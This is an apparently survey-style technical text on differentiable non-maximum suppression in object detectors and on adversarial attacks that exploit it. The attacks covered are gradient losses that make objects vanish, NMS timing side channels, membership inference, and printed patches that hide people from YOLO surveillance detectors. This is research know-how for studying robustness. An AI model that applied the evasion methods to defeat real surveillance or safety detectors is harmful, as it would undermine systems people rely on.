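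Without the lower limit of zero, the recursion is the linear equation $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{r}$. Its solution is $(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{P})^{-1}\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because $\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{P}$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. The solution can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the last step clips it:

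$$\mathbf{r} \approx \mathrm{clip}\bigl((\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{P})^{-1}\mathbf{s}\bigr).$$

For the three boxes, this gives rescores of 0.90, 0.315 and 0.205, the same as the recursion. The inverse also includes the indirect effects that pass from one box to the next. Each unit of A's score directly lowers C's rescore by 0.25. But A also lowers B's rescore, which weakens B's suppression of C and raises C's rescore by 0.29. Raising A's score therefore raises C's rescore slightly.

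Clipping only at the end can give different scores from applying the limit at every step. With yes-or-no pruning at a threshold of 0.5, the matrix formula gives B a score of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. It then subtracts −0.1 from C's score of 0.6, which raises it to 0.7. The final clip sets B to zero but leaves C at 0.7, so the formula no longer reproduces greedy NMS, even with the exact pruning function.

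### Grouping and masking

Kumar and colleagues next divide the boxes into the groups that greedy NMS creates, each containing a kept box and the boxes it deletes. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B form one group and C forms another.

Within a group, greedy NMS considers only the overlap with the top box. Kumar and colleagues copy this with a mask $\mathbf{M}$ that keeps the first column of the group's matrix and sets the other entries to zero. A matrix of this form is easy to invert, because changing the sign of the masked part is enough:

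$$(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{M} \odot \mathbf{P})^{-1} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{M} \odot \mathbf{P},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The inverse disappears from the calculation. The top box of each group keeps its score, and every other box in the group gets

$$r_i \approx \mathrm{clip}\bigl(s_i - p(o_{i1})\, s_1\bigr),$$

where box 1 is the top box. The three rescores are now 0.90 for A, 0.315 for B and 0.60 for C. Grouping has restored C to its full score, as greedy NMS would.

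The mask has no effect in this example because no group has more than two boxes. At a threshold of 0.2, all three boxes would be in A's group. C's rescore would be 0.205 without the mask and 0.375 with it, because the mask would stop B from lowering C's score.

These steps also correct the error in the matrix formula. The grouped and masked calculation is soft only because of its pruning function. With yes-or-no pruning, it subtracts the top score from each lower score in the group and clips the result to zero, so it agrees with greedy NMS.

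| Rule applied to the three boxes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy NMS, threshold 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Soft-NMS, linear | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Soft-NMS, Gaussian, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Matrix formula, yes-or-no pruning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Matrix formula, linear pruning | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.205 |
| GrooMeD-NMS, linear pruning | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.60 |

### The gradient it provides

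With linear pruning, B's rescore in GrooMeD-NMS is $s_B - o_{AB}\, s_A$. Its derivative is 1 with respect to B's score, −0.54 with respect to A's score, and −0.9 with respect to the boxes' IoU, $o_{AB}$. Greedy NMS deletes B, so all three would be zero. If B is the box that fits the object, a loss on the rescores can raise B's score, lower A's, or move the boxes apart. Moving B one unit to the right lowers the IoU by about 0.12, which raises B's rescore by about 0.11.

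The same gradient would help an attacker with the runner-up problem. The derivatives of the sum of the rescores are 0.46 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, so an attack that lowers this sum starts lowering B's score before B has replaced A. A pre-NMS loss does this too, so the softened rule adds little for hiding objects.

The clip also makes the gradient zero for any box whose new score would otherwise be negative. This happens to B once its IoU with A exceeds 0.89, so a close duplicate gets no gradient of its own, even if it fits the object better than A.

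Grouping brings back a jump at the NMS threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the value Kumar and colleagues use, B keeps its full score of 0.80 if its IoU with A is just below 0.4, but joins A's group and drops to about 0.44 if the IoU is just above. The final selection is also a hard step, since GrooMeD-NMS outputs only boxes with a rescore of at least 0.3. B passes with a rescore of 0.315. If both original scores were halved, to 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B, the same overlap would give B a rescore of 0.16, and it would fail. Greedy NMS would delete B in both cases.

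### Why the sort stayed hard

Sorting is the remaining discrete step, and it has the same effect as in Soft-NMS. If A's score falls from 0.81 to 0.79, B becomes the top box and its group includes both neighbours. C's rescore then drops from 0.60 to 0.17.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to soften the sort. They needed a method that could reorder the overlap matrix along with the scores, because the two must stay in the same order. Most soft sorting methods can reorder only the list they sort. The team found two that could also reorder the matrix, both with complexity that grows with the square of the number of boxes, and implemented one of them, SoftSort.

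SoftSort replaces each position in the ranking with a weighted mixture of boxes. The weights depend on how close each box's score is to the score that belongs in that position, and a temperature sets how quickly they fall with distance. For boxes A, B and C with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, a temperature of 0.1 makes the "first box" about 71% A and 26% B, with the rest C. At a temperature of 0.01 it is more than 99.9% A. The mixture is then accurate, but its gradient is almost zero.

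A single temperature also has to suit every pair of boxes in the image. If two duplicates differ by 0.001 in score and two separate objects differ by 0.3, a temperature that separates the duplicates gives no useful gradient for the objects. Kumar and colleagues report that the method depended too much on the temperature to separate the ranks and that its gradients were too unreliable for training, so they went back to the ordinary sort.

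### Choosing a pruning function

Besides the linear function, Kumar and colleagues tested an exponential one taken from the Gaussian version of Soft-NMS and a sigmoidal one, which is a smoothed version of the threshold itself:

$$p(o) = 1 - e^{-o^2/\tau}, \qquad p(o) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{o - N_t}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is a temperature. They trained a detector with each function to find cars in KITTI, a collection of road scenes, and measured its AP. The table shows the results next to the amount of suppression each function gives at three overlaps.

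| Pruning function | IoU 0.25 | IoU 0.54 | IoU 1 | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 14.32 |
| Exponential, $\tau$ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 9.26 |
| Exponential, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 13.85 |
| Exponential, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 13.79 |
| Sigmoidal, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 13.21 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the other functions do worse because their gradients vanish at overlaps near 0 or 1. This may be true of the exponential function at a temperature of 0.1, which is almost flat above an IoU of 0.8. But it doesn't explain the worst result, which came at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the slope stays between 0.68 and 0.86 for every overlap above 0.4, and boxes that overlap less are in different groups anyway.

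Weak suppression is a likelier cause. At a temperature of 1, even an exact copy of the top box keeps 37% of its score, so many duplicates can pass the cutoff of 0.3. Another of their tests supports this explanation. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 with linear pruning also lets duplicates through, and the AP fell to 9.65%, nearly as low. A relaxation can therefore have good gradients and still fail because it no longer removes duplicates.

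### What it gained in training

The KITTI task is to estimate the position, size and orientation of cars in three dimensions from a single photograph. Kumar and colleagues trained on 3,712 images and tested on 3,769. A detection counted as correct if its three-dimensional IoU with a real car was at least 0.7, which is a demanding standard for a single image. The main results are for cars of moderate difficulty, which KITTI defines by how large the car appears and how much of it is hidden.

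Training with GrooMeD-NMS kept the usual losses on the candidate boxes and added a second loss after the NMS step. This loss, a form of AP, trained the detector to rank the best-fitting box for each real car above all the others in the same image. Its weight in the total loss was only 0.05. Raising the weight to 1 reduced the detector's AP to 7.26%, so the second loss worked as a small addition to the usual losses but could not replace them.

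AP rose from 13.55% for an existing detector to 14.32% with GrooMeD-NMS in training. Kumar and colleagues also trained their detector without the new layer but with its confidence head, and AP reached 13.89%. The confidence head is an extra output that estimates how well each box fits in three dimensions. The layer therefore accounts for 0.43 points of the 0.77-point improvement.

The GrooMeD-NMS layer helped only when used with the confidence head. Without that head, adding the layer lowered the AP from 12.10% to 11.21%. Kumar and colleagues explain that classification scores are poorly suited to judging position.

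The gain also depended on several other choices. Leaving out the mask gave 13.74%, an NMS threshold of 0.3 gave 13.32%, and replacing the ranking loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which treats each box separately, gave 12.74%. All three are below the 13.89% from training without the layer. Kumar and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a gain of 0.43 points is.

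For moderate cars, the layer helped only with choosing a box that fitted closely, which is where the method should produce a gain. When a three-dimensional IoU of 0.5 was enough for a correct detection, the AP for these cars was 41.07% with or without the layer. On a different split of the images, the complete method also beat the retrained baseline, 10.87% to 10.21%.

The new layer wasn't needed at inference. When Kumar and colleagues trained with GrooMeD-NMS and then switched back to classical NMS, they measured an AP of 14.31%, practically the same as with GrooMeD-NMS. The baseline detector got 13.55% with classical NMS and 13.51% with GrooMeD-NMS. From this they conclude that GrooMeD-NMS is an excellent approximation. The evidence supports that conclusion for AP on KITTI cars, but it doesn't show that the two rules return the same boxes. Extra boxes that rank low have little effect on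 AP, but an attacker who wants to know whether one particular box will survive needs the exact result.

In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced each box's score with its true three-dimensional IoU, which no detector could know, and ran classical NMS. AP rose from 13.55% to 73.10%, so the detector was already producing many good boxes but ranking them badly. A gradient through NMS can penalize the network for ranking boxes wrongly, but the network still has to estimate distance from a single photograph.

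### Later relaxations

Newer work has softened a different rule. *Differentiable NMS via Sinkhorn Matching for End-to-End Fabric Defect Detection* treats suppression as a matching problem between the candidate boxes and a smaller number of regions where defects may be. The method first finds the regions by clustering. It then gives each pair of box $j$ and region $k$ a cost,

$$C_{jk} = \alpha(1 - s_j) + \beta\, d_{\text{feat}}(j,k) + \gamma\, d_{\text{spatial}}(j,k),$$

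which is low if the box has a high score and resembles the region in appearance and position. The three Greek letters are weights.

An exact matching would pair each region with at most one box. The relaxed version computes $e^{-C_{jk}/\tau}$ for every pair and puts the results in a table. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then repeatedly rescales the table's rows and columns so that each adds up to 1. Ten rounds give a table of soft assignments. Each output is an average of the boxes, weighted by their assignments to one region.

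Unlike greedy NMS, the method therefore blends boxes, much as the older face detectors did. In the formula as published, the assignments depend only on appearance and position, even though the cost includes the confidence score. The score term, $\alpha(1 - s_j)$, is the same for every region, so it multiplies a box's whole row by one number, and the first rescaling of the rows cancels it. The score still affects the training loss and the averaged output, but a gradient through the assignments does not capture how a box's score affects its selection.

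The method did improve detection on a set of fabric images with 20 kinds of defect. Replacing standard NMS with the soft matching raised the mAP from 41.61% to 43.94%, and further changes to the system raised it to 46.85%. The temperature mattered here too. The full system reached only 42.85% at a temperature of 0.01, where the assignments are nearly all-or-nothing, and 45.61% at 0.5, where they are too diffuse. The paper's COCO results compare detectors built on different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the matching.

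Other recent work has moved away from softened rules. For example, *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains a network to rescore the boxes by matching each real object to one detection.

Kumar, who was lead author on the GrooMeD-NMS paper, returned to the method in a doctoral thesis, *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025). The thesis presents it as a way to handle hidden and difficult objects, and repeats the original results. The chapter on GrooMeD-NMS ends with a one-line limitation, that the method "does not fully solve the generalization issue". Later chapters turn to other problems, including large vehicles and changes in camera height. In tests with cameras at different heights, the thesis identifies errors in estimated depth as the largest source of failure. Its closing list of open problems does not include NMS.

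## Estimating a gradient for the exact rule

Training or an attack can use exact NMS if another calculation supplies the gradient. The output is then the same list of boxes a user would get, which a softened rule doesn't guarantee. But the gradient is not that of the function that produced the output, so it may point in a poor direction.

### Comparing the output with a better one

*End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression*, by Li Wan, David Eigen and Rob Fergus, brings NMS into training without estimating its derivative. The method runs NMS on each training image to get a list of kept boxes, $K$. It then builds a second list, $K'$, from the highest-scoring candidate that overlaps each real object closely enough. The loss is the difference in cost between the two lists:

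$$L = C(K') - C(K).$$

The cost $C$ is the sum of $(1-r)^2$ over the listed boxes whose score $r$ is below 1, plus a penalty for high scores in the background.

Suppose there are two boxes, A at 0.90 and B at 0.80, and the object exactly fills B. NMS keeps A, but $K'$ contains B. The background penalties cancel, so the loss is $(1-0.8)^2 - (1-0.9)^2 = 0.03$. Its derivative is −0.4 with respect to B's score and 0.2 with respect to A's, so gradient descent raises B's score and lowers A's. With a step size of 0.1, B is at 0.84 and A at 0.88 after one step, and B is at 0.87 and A at 0.86 after two. B now ranks first, so NMS keeps it, and the loss is zero because the two lists match.

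NMS selects which boxes enter the loss, and the gradient passes only through their scores. The loss also doesn't jump in this example, because it reaches zero exactly where the two scores tie.

On PASCAL VOC 2007, a photo dataset with 20 object classes, the new loss raised mAP from 40.8% to 43.3% while the network that extracts image features stayed fixed. Training that network too raised mAP to 46.5%. Some of the first gain may not come from NMS, because the older training procedure collected difficult background examples only occasionally, whereas the new loss finds them in every image.

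Luo, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *NMS-Loss*, also run greedy NMS to find its mistakes, but they correct the boxes' positions as well as their scores. If NMS keeps a surplus box $b_m$ for a person, a "pull" loss draws it towards that person's highest-scoring box, $b_{\max}$. If a kept box $b_m$ deletes a box $b_i$ that belongs to someone else, a "push" loss moves $b_i$ away:

$$L_{\text{pull}} = -s_m \ln\bigl(1 - N_t + \mathrm{IoU}(b_{\max}, b_m)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{push}} = -s_i \ln\bigl(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_m)\bigr).$$

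If A and B are on two different people, deleting B adds 0.62 to the push loss. The gradient moves only the lower-scoring box of each pair, because the higher-scoring one usually fits better. The push loss applies only when the predicted boxes overlap more than the people's real boxes do, so it doesn't separate the boxes of people who really are that close together.

On CityPersons, the two losses together cut the miss rate from 11.20% to 10.08%. Each loss alone gave about half that reduction, with a miss rate of 10.58% for pull and 10.61% for push. On Caltech, another pedestrian dataset, the miss rate fell from 6.61% to 5.92%. The method works only for detectors with a single class.

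### Slopes for a function made of steps

Henderson and Ferrari define two "pseudogradients" for piecewise-constant functions to estimate the missing derivative. Both use the nearest steps beyond the flat stretch.

Suppose an image has one real object, one correct detection of it, and two false positives that score 0.9 and 0.4. None of the boxes overlap. The AP is 1/3 if the correct detection ranks last, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1 if it ranks first, so the AP steps up when the correct detection's score passes 0.4 and again when it passes 0.9.

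The symmetric difference estimator finds the smallest increase and the smallest decrease in the score that change the AP, then averages the two slopes. At a score of 0.80, an increase of 0.10 raises the AP by 0.50, a slope of 5. A decrease of 0.40 lowers it by 0.17, a slope of 0.42. The average is 2.7.

The mean envelope estimator instead joins the top corners of the steps with one line and the bottom corners with another. Between 0.4 and 0.9, those lines have slopes of 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67.

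| Score of the correct detection | AP | True derivative | Symmetric difference | Mean envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.89 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 0.67 |

The symmetric difference grows without limit as the score nears a step, which can cause a huge change to the network when only a tiny one is needed. The envelope avoids this, but it is flat before the first step and after the last. Henderson and Ferrari switch back to the symmetric difference in those regions and set a minimum distance to the step.

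### Average precision after NMS

A detector produces thousands of scores, and testing each one separately would take too long. Henderson and Ferrari use the fact that AP can change only when a true positive and a false positive swap places. One pass down the ranked list finds the smallest increase in each score that changes AP, and one pass up finds the smallest such decrease.

NMS complicates this because changing a score can also change which boxes survive. A third pass therefore finds real objects that NMS has left without a detection. For each one, it adds a gradient that raises the scores of the deleted boxes on that object and lowers the scores of the boxes that deleted them. If the object fills box B in the three-box example, the gradient raises B's score and lowers A's.

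Two approximations keep the running time proportional to the number of boxes. The first leaves out cascades, such as the effect of A on C in the example, where C survives because A deletes B. The second assumes in some cases that a deleted box covers the same object as the box that deleted it, which is often wrong in a crowd.

Henderson and Ferrari trained Fast R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with each estimator and compared it with the standard version on PASCAL VOC 2007. They built it on two image networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

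| Training images | Network | Standard mAP (%) | Symmetric difference (%) | Mean envelope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | AlexNet | 52.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| VOC 2007 | VGG16 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| VOC 2007 and 2012 | AlexNet | 53.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| VOC 2007 and 2012 | VGG16 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 62.5 |

They describe the performance as equivalent, although the standard detector does better in three of the four comparisons. Training failed within 100 iterations if they removed either the penalty on large scores or the cap on large gradients.

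Henderson and Ferrari suggest three reasons why there was no gain. Only about 20% of the scores get a nonzero gradient, compared with 100% in ordinary training. The mAP also varies a lot from one small batch to the next, and its average over small batches differs from the mAP over the whole dataset. The last two problems come from using mAP as the loss and would remain even with a perfect derivative for NMS. Adding the 2012 images raised the VGG16 result by 3.6 points with the envelope estimator, compared with 1.1 points for standard training.

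### Exact forward, smooth backward

Attackers faced a similar problem with defended image classifiers. A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients, for example by adding a non-differentiable step before the classifier. The classifier may then seem robust even though small changes to the image can still make it misclassify.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially.

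Their technique for non-differentiable steps is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker finds a smooth function $g$ that approximates the non-differentiable step $f$. Each iteration uses $f$ to compute the output and the loss, then uses the derivative of $g$ in place of that of $f$ in the backward pass. If $f$ changes its input only slightly, $g$ can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a library of attack software, includes a wrapper that makes this replacement for any module.

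Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. But when Athalye and colleagues also replaced the exact step with the smooth function in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

They tested BPDA on classifiers, not on NMS, but the same recipe would apply. An attacker would run greedy NMS forward and use a smooth rule, such as GrooMeD-NMS, backward. If the attacker wants to lower the total score of the three-box output, the choice of stand-in gives these derivatives:

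| Backward rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy NMS itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GrooMeD-NMS, linear pruning | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either stand-in gives B a gradient before B replaces A. With the identity, the gradient equals the gradient of the sum of all the candidates' scores, so in this case BPDA is equivalent to using a pre-NMS loss.

The loss can still block the gradient. If the attacker lowers the sum of the squared output scores instead, B gets no gradient under any of the three rules, because greedy NMS has set B's output score to zero and the slope of a square at zero is zero. If the aim is to create phantom boxes, the confidence cutoff needs a stand-in too.

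Athalye and colleagues also list signs of gradient masking that would be useful for testing detectors. For example, random search may find successful attacks that a gradient-based method misses, or a larger perturbation budget may not lead to more successes. If a detector resists attacks that use a loss on its final list but shows these signs, its apparent robustness may be due to NMS.

### Averaging over random noise

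Adding random noise to the scores makes the average output of NMS change gradually as the scores change, rather than in jumps. Suppose A scores 0.82, B 0.80 and C 0.60, and each score receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In most runs, A ranks first and NMS returns A and C. In about 39% of runs, B ranks first and NMS deletes both A and C, so the expected number of boxes is about 1.61.

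| A's score | Boxes from greedy NMS | Expected boxes with noise | Derivative for A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 1.92 | 2.1 |
| 0.82 | 2 | 1.61 | 5.4 |
| 0.78 | 1 | 1.39 | 5.4 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.08 | 2.1 |

The expected number falls smoothly as A's score drops, while the exact number jumps from 2 to 1. The expected number also has a derivative with respect to B's score, with the opposite sign.

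Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, developed this idea for discrete problems such as ranking and finding shortest paths. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, extend it to almost any function that a program can evaluate, which would include NMS. For a function $f$ of the scores $s$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient is

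$$\nabla_s\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s + \sigma z)\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s+\sigma z)\, z\bigr],$$

where $z$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The right-hand side contains no derivative of $f$. A program can run exact NMS many times with different noise, multiply each result by the noise that produced it, and average.

The average is correct in the long run, but individual runs vary widely. With A at 0.82, the true derivative is 5.4 and an estimate from one run has a standard deviation of about 32. Subtracting the average number of boxes from each result before multiplying leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to about 8.4. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to 0.84. A real image needs more runs because unrelated decisions elsewhere in the image also change the number of boxes, which adds variation to every estimate.

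The amount of noise matters as much as the number of runs. If the standard deviation is only 0.01 and A scores 0.90, B almost never ranks first and the gradient nearly disappears. With too much noise, even boxes with very different scores can swap ranks. Petersen and colleagues found in a shortest-path task that the best noise level fell as the number of samples grew.

Their experiments suggest that the method could handle sorting, the step that GrooMeD-NMS did not relax. With 256 samples of Gaussian noise, a network put five images of four-digit numbers in entirely the right order 82.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% with SoftSort. The best result, 85.1%, took 32,768 samples, at which point sorting became the slowest part of training. NMS involves far more than five items, and Petersen and colleagues warn that matching a purpose-built relaxation may take a very large number of samples.

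Noise can also help defend detectors. *Detection as Regression* (2020) adds noise to the image instead of the scores and takes the median of the detector's outputs, which guarantees bounds on how far a limited perturbation can move a predicted box.

### Rewarding random selections

*Learning Globally Optimized Object Detector via Policy Gradient* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2018) uses randomness to train a detector for mAP. The approach comes from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes random choices and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward.

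Here, a choice is a set of boxes and the reward is its mAP. Choosing 10 boxes from 1,000 candidates, each with 80 possible classes, allows about $3 \times 10^{42}$ sets. The researchers therefore start with a trained detector, assume that it already classifies the boxes correctly, and sample only 10 sets per image according to the boxes' scores. They also run real NMS and use the mAP of its output as the baseline. Each sampled set pushes its boxes' scores up if its mAP is above the baseline and down if it is below.

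On COCO, this raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 36.3% to 38.3%, and that of a stronger version from 37.7% to 39.5%. Rao and colleagues say the original detectors had stopped improving with ordinary training. The best results came from combining the new gradient with the usual classification loss, but the new gradient alone brought Faster R-CNN to 37.6%.

The reward here uses NMS as its standard, but the gradient describes the random selection and doesn't show how changing one score would affect the output of greedy NMS.

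### Bias, variance and cost

An estimate is biased if it would still be wrong after averaging over any number of samples, and it has high variance if individual estimates differ widely. The methods trade off bias, variance and the amount of computation differently.

| Method | Tested on | Main source of bias | Variance | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured loss and NMS-Loss | Detectors with NMS | Treats the choice of boxes as fixed | No random sampling | One run of NMS per image |
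| Pseudogradients | Detectors with NMS | Ignores cascades | High between batches | Time proportional to the number of boxes |
| Policy gradient | Detectors with NMS | Describes random selection, not NMS | Depends on 10 samples | mAP for every sampled set |
| BPDA | Image classifiers | Differences between the stand-in and the exact rule | No random sampling | Stand-in's backward pass and often more iterations |
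| Noise smoothing | Sorting, shortest paths, rendering and other tasks | Differences between the noisy and the exact rule | High with few samples | Many runs of the function |

BPDA and noise smoothing are general tools, and their developers did not apply them to NMS. The other methods have been tested on real detectors, but on different datasets and from different starting points, so their gains can't be used to rank them. Still, the clear improvements came from methods that use NMS to choose or weight boxes in a fairly ordinary loss. The most direct attempt to estimate the derivative of AP after NMS only matched standard training.

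### Running time as a signal

An attacker who can only send images to a detector and read its answers has no scores to differentiate. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that the running time of NMS can partly replace those scores. A detector that is more confident about an object passes more candidates to NMS, which then takes longer. The attack measures this running time to hide an object, whereas latency attacks try to increase it.

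The researchers tested the idea on YOLOv3 with greedy NMS. For images of single objects, the rank correlation between the number of boxes and the running time was 0.83. Repeating the object in a 3 × 3 grid raised the correlation to 0.86, and a 7 × 7 grid raised it to 0.90. A remote attacker sees only the total time, but can estimate the network's share by sending black images of various sizes, on which NMS does almost no work. The correlation remained high when they sent images over a network connection.

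To hide an object, the attacker makes 20 randomly altered copies of its image, tiles each one and times the detector's response. The attacker then changes the image by an average of the 20 alterations, weighted by how much each one shortened or lengthened the running time, and repeats the process until the detector no longer reports the object. This is much like the noise method above, with noise added to the pixels and running time as the function.

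Biton and colleagues compared this with a version of the same attack that used only whether the detector found the object. On 280 COCO images, the attack with timing needed significantly smaller perturbations. This is probably because the simpler version gives all 20 copies the same weight while the detector still finds the object in every one, so the copies provide no information. They did not compare the attack with timing with the strongest existing attacks of this kind, so the size of its advantage over those is unknown.

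An attacker can also use timing to learn about the training data. The team trained a YOLO detector on 2,000 images of people and timed it on those images and on 2,000 others, each tiled in a 5 × 5 grid. NMS took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the training images but for only 2.9% of the others. The timing of a single image is weak evidence, but an attacker with enough images from the same source could tell whether the detector had been trained on them.

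Times that long also point to a slow implementation, and fast parallel code would probably weaken the signal. Making NMS always take the same time would remove it, but every image would then take as long as the worst case, which Biton and colleagues put at minutes or even hours for greedy NMS. They suggest faster parallel versions or detectors without NMS.

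## Losses on candidate boxes that make objects disappear

An attacker who can read a detector's candidate boxes can hide an object without a gradient through NMS. Greedy NMS never creates a box or raises a score, so every box in the final list was already a candidate above the confidence cutoff. If the attacker lowers the score of every candidate on the object below the cutoff, the final list will contain no box for it.

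Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidates that overlap the object, $s_i$ the confidence score of candidate $i$, and $t$ the cutoff. The object disappears if

$$\max_{i \in \mathcal{R}} s_i < t.$$

This is enough at any NMS threshold. It is also necessary for clearing a whole class from the image, because greedy NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box of each class. It isn't necessary for hiding one object in a crowd, where a neighbour's box may cause NMS to delete the remaining candidates.

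### Choosing the loss

Many attacks use the maximum itself as the loss, as the condition suggests. Others add up the scores, count only the part of each score above the cutoff (a hinge loss), or weight each box $b_i$ by its IoU with the object's real box $b^*$. The table gives the derivatives of these losses for the earlier boxes A, B and C, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The cutoff is 0.25 and the object exactly fills box B.

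| Loss to minimise | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | $\sum_i s_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | $\sum_i \max(0,\, s_i - t)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU-weighted | $-\sum_i \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b^*)\,\ln(1 - s_i)$ | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Only the maximum has the runner-up problem, because B and C get no gradient while A has the highest score. Suppose each step lowers the score of every box that has a gradient by 0.1. Bringing all three scores below 0.25 then takes 17 steps with the maximum, which lowers one score at a time, and 7 with the sum or the hinge. The difference is smaller for real boxes because they share pixels.

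The sum has a different weakness. It keeps lowering the scores of boxes that are already below the cutoff, so after 7 steps C has a score of 0, even though 0.2 would have been enough. An attack with a limited perturbation budget could waste it on these boxes while another box stays above the cutoff. The hinge avoids this because a box's gradient becomes zero once its score is below the cutoff.

The logarithm in the weighted loss also matters because scores usually come from a sigmoid, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The derivatives of the sum with respect to the network's raw outputs are 0.09 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.24 for C, so the most confident box has the smallest gradient. The derivatives of the weighted loss are 0.48 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.32 for C.

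### Keeping more proposals as targets

An early attack of this kind was Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, developed to make a detector mislabel objects. DAG gives each region proposal $n$ a wrong class $l'_n$ in place of its correct class $l_n$, and minimises

$$L = \sum_n \left[ f_{l_n} - f_{l'_n} \right],$$

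where $f_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$. This lowers the correct class and raises the wrong one. Choosing "background" as the wrong class for every proposal would hide the objects instead. Each iteration includes only the proposals that the network still classifies correctly, so a proposal drops out once the attack has succeeded on it, much as with the hinge.

DAG attacks two-stage detectors, whose region proposals can change when the image changes. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold of the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack. NMS then deleted fewer boxes, so the average number of proposals per image rose from about 300 to about 3,000. From these they kept the proposals that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class.

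The attacker raises the NMS threshold so that NMS removes fewer proposals, without approximating NMS or differentiating through it. This leaves so many targets that almost any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already dealt with. The attack grew stronger as the threshold rose, but it also needed more iterations.

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on four versions of Faster R-CNN with the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The detectors' mAP ranged from 58.70% to 72.07% without the attack, and DAG's perturbations reduced it to between 1.95% and 5.92%. When their rows and columns were shuffled, the same perturbations lowered the mAP by less than half a point, so their effect depended on their pattern and not just their size. But the perturbations worked poorly on other networks. Those computed for a detector built on the ZFNet image network only reduced the mAP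 of a VGG16 detector from 69.14% to 66.01%.

### Patches that hide people

DAG changes pixels all over the image, which an attacker standing in front of a camera can't do. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch about 40 cm across that a person holds in front of their body. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch onto each detected person, and adjusted the patch's pixels by gradient descent. Random rotation, scaling, noise and lighting changes prepared the patch for real cameras. Their loss was

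$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}.$$

The first term favours colours that a printer can reproduce, and the second favours smooth patterns. The third is the maximum objectness score among the candidate boxes in the image.

They also tried lowering the score for the class "person", and lowering the product of that score and the objectness. The table shows the share of people the detector still found with each patch. Without a patch, the share is 100% because they used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered images as the correct answers.

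| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Lowers class score | 77.58 |
| Lowers product of class score and objectness | 39.31 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46 |

Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, trained to lower the product of the class score and objectness, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness alone avoids this problem because objectness counts towards the confidence score of every class. Yang found a related side effect in work on face detectors, where a baseline patch came to look like a person and caused false detections.

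The hinge loss in *DPAttack* (2020) sums $\max(0, f_i^c - t)$ over every box $i$ and every class $c$, so a box that changes from "person" to "teddy bear" still adds to the loss. The attack took second place in a competition on fooling object detectors.

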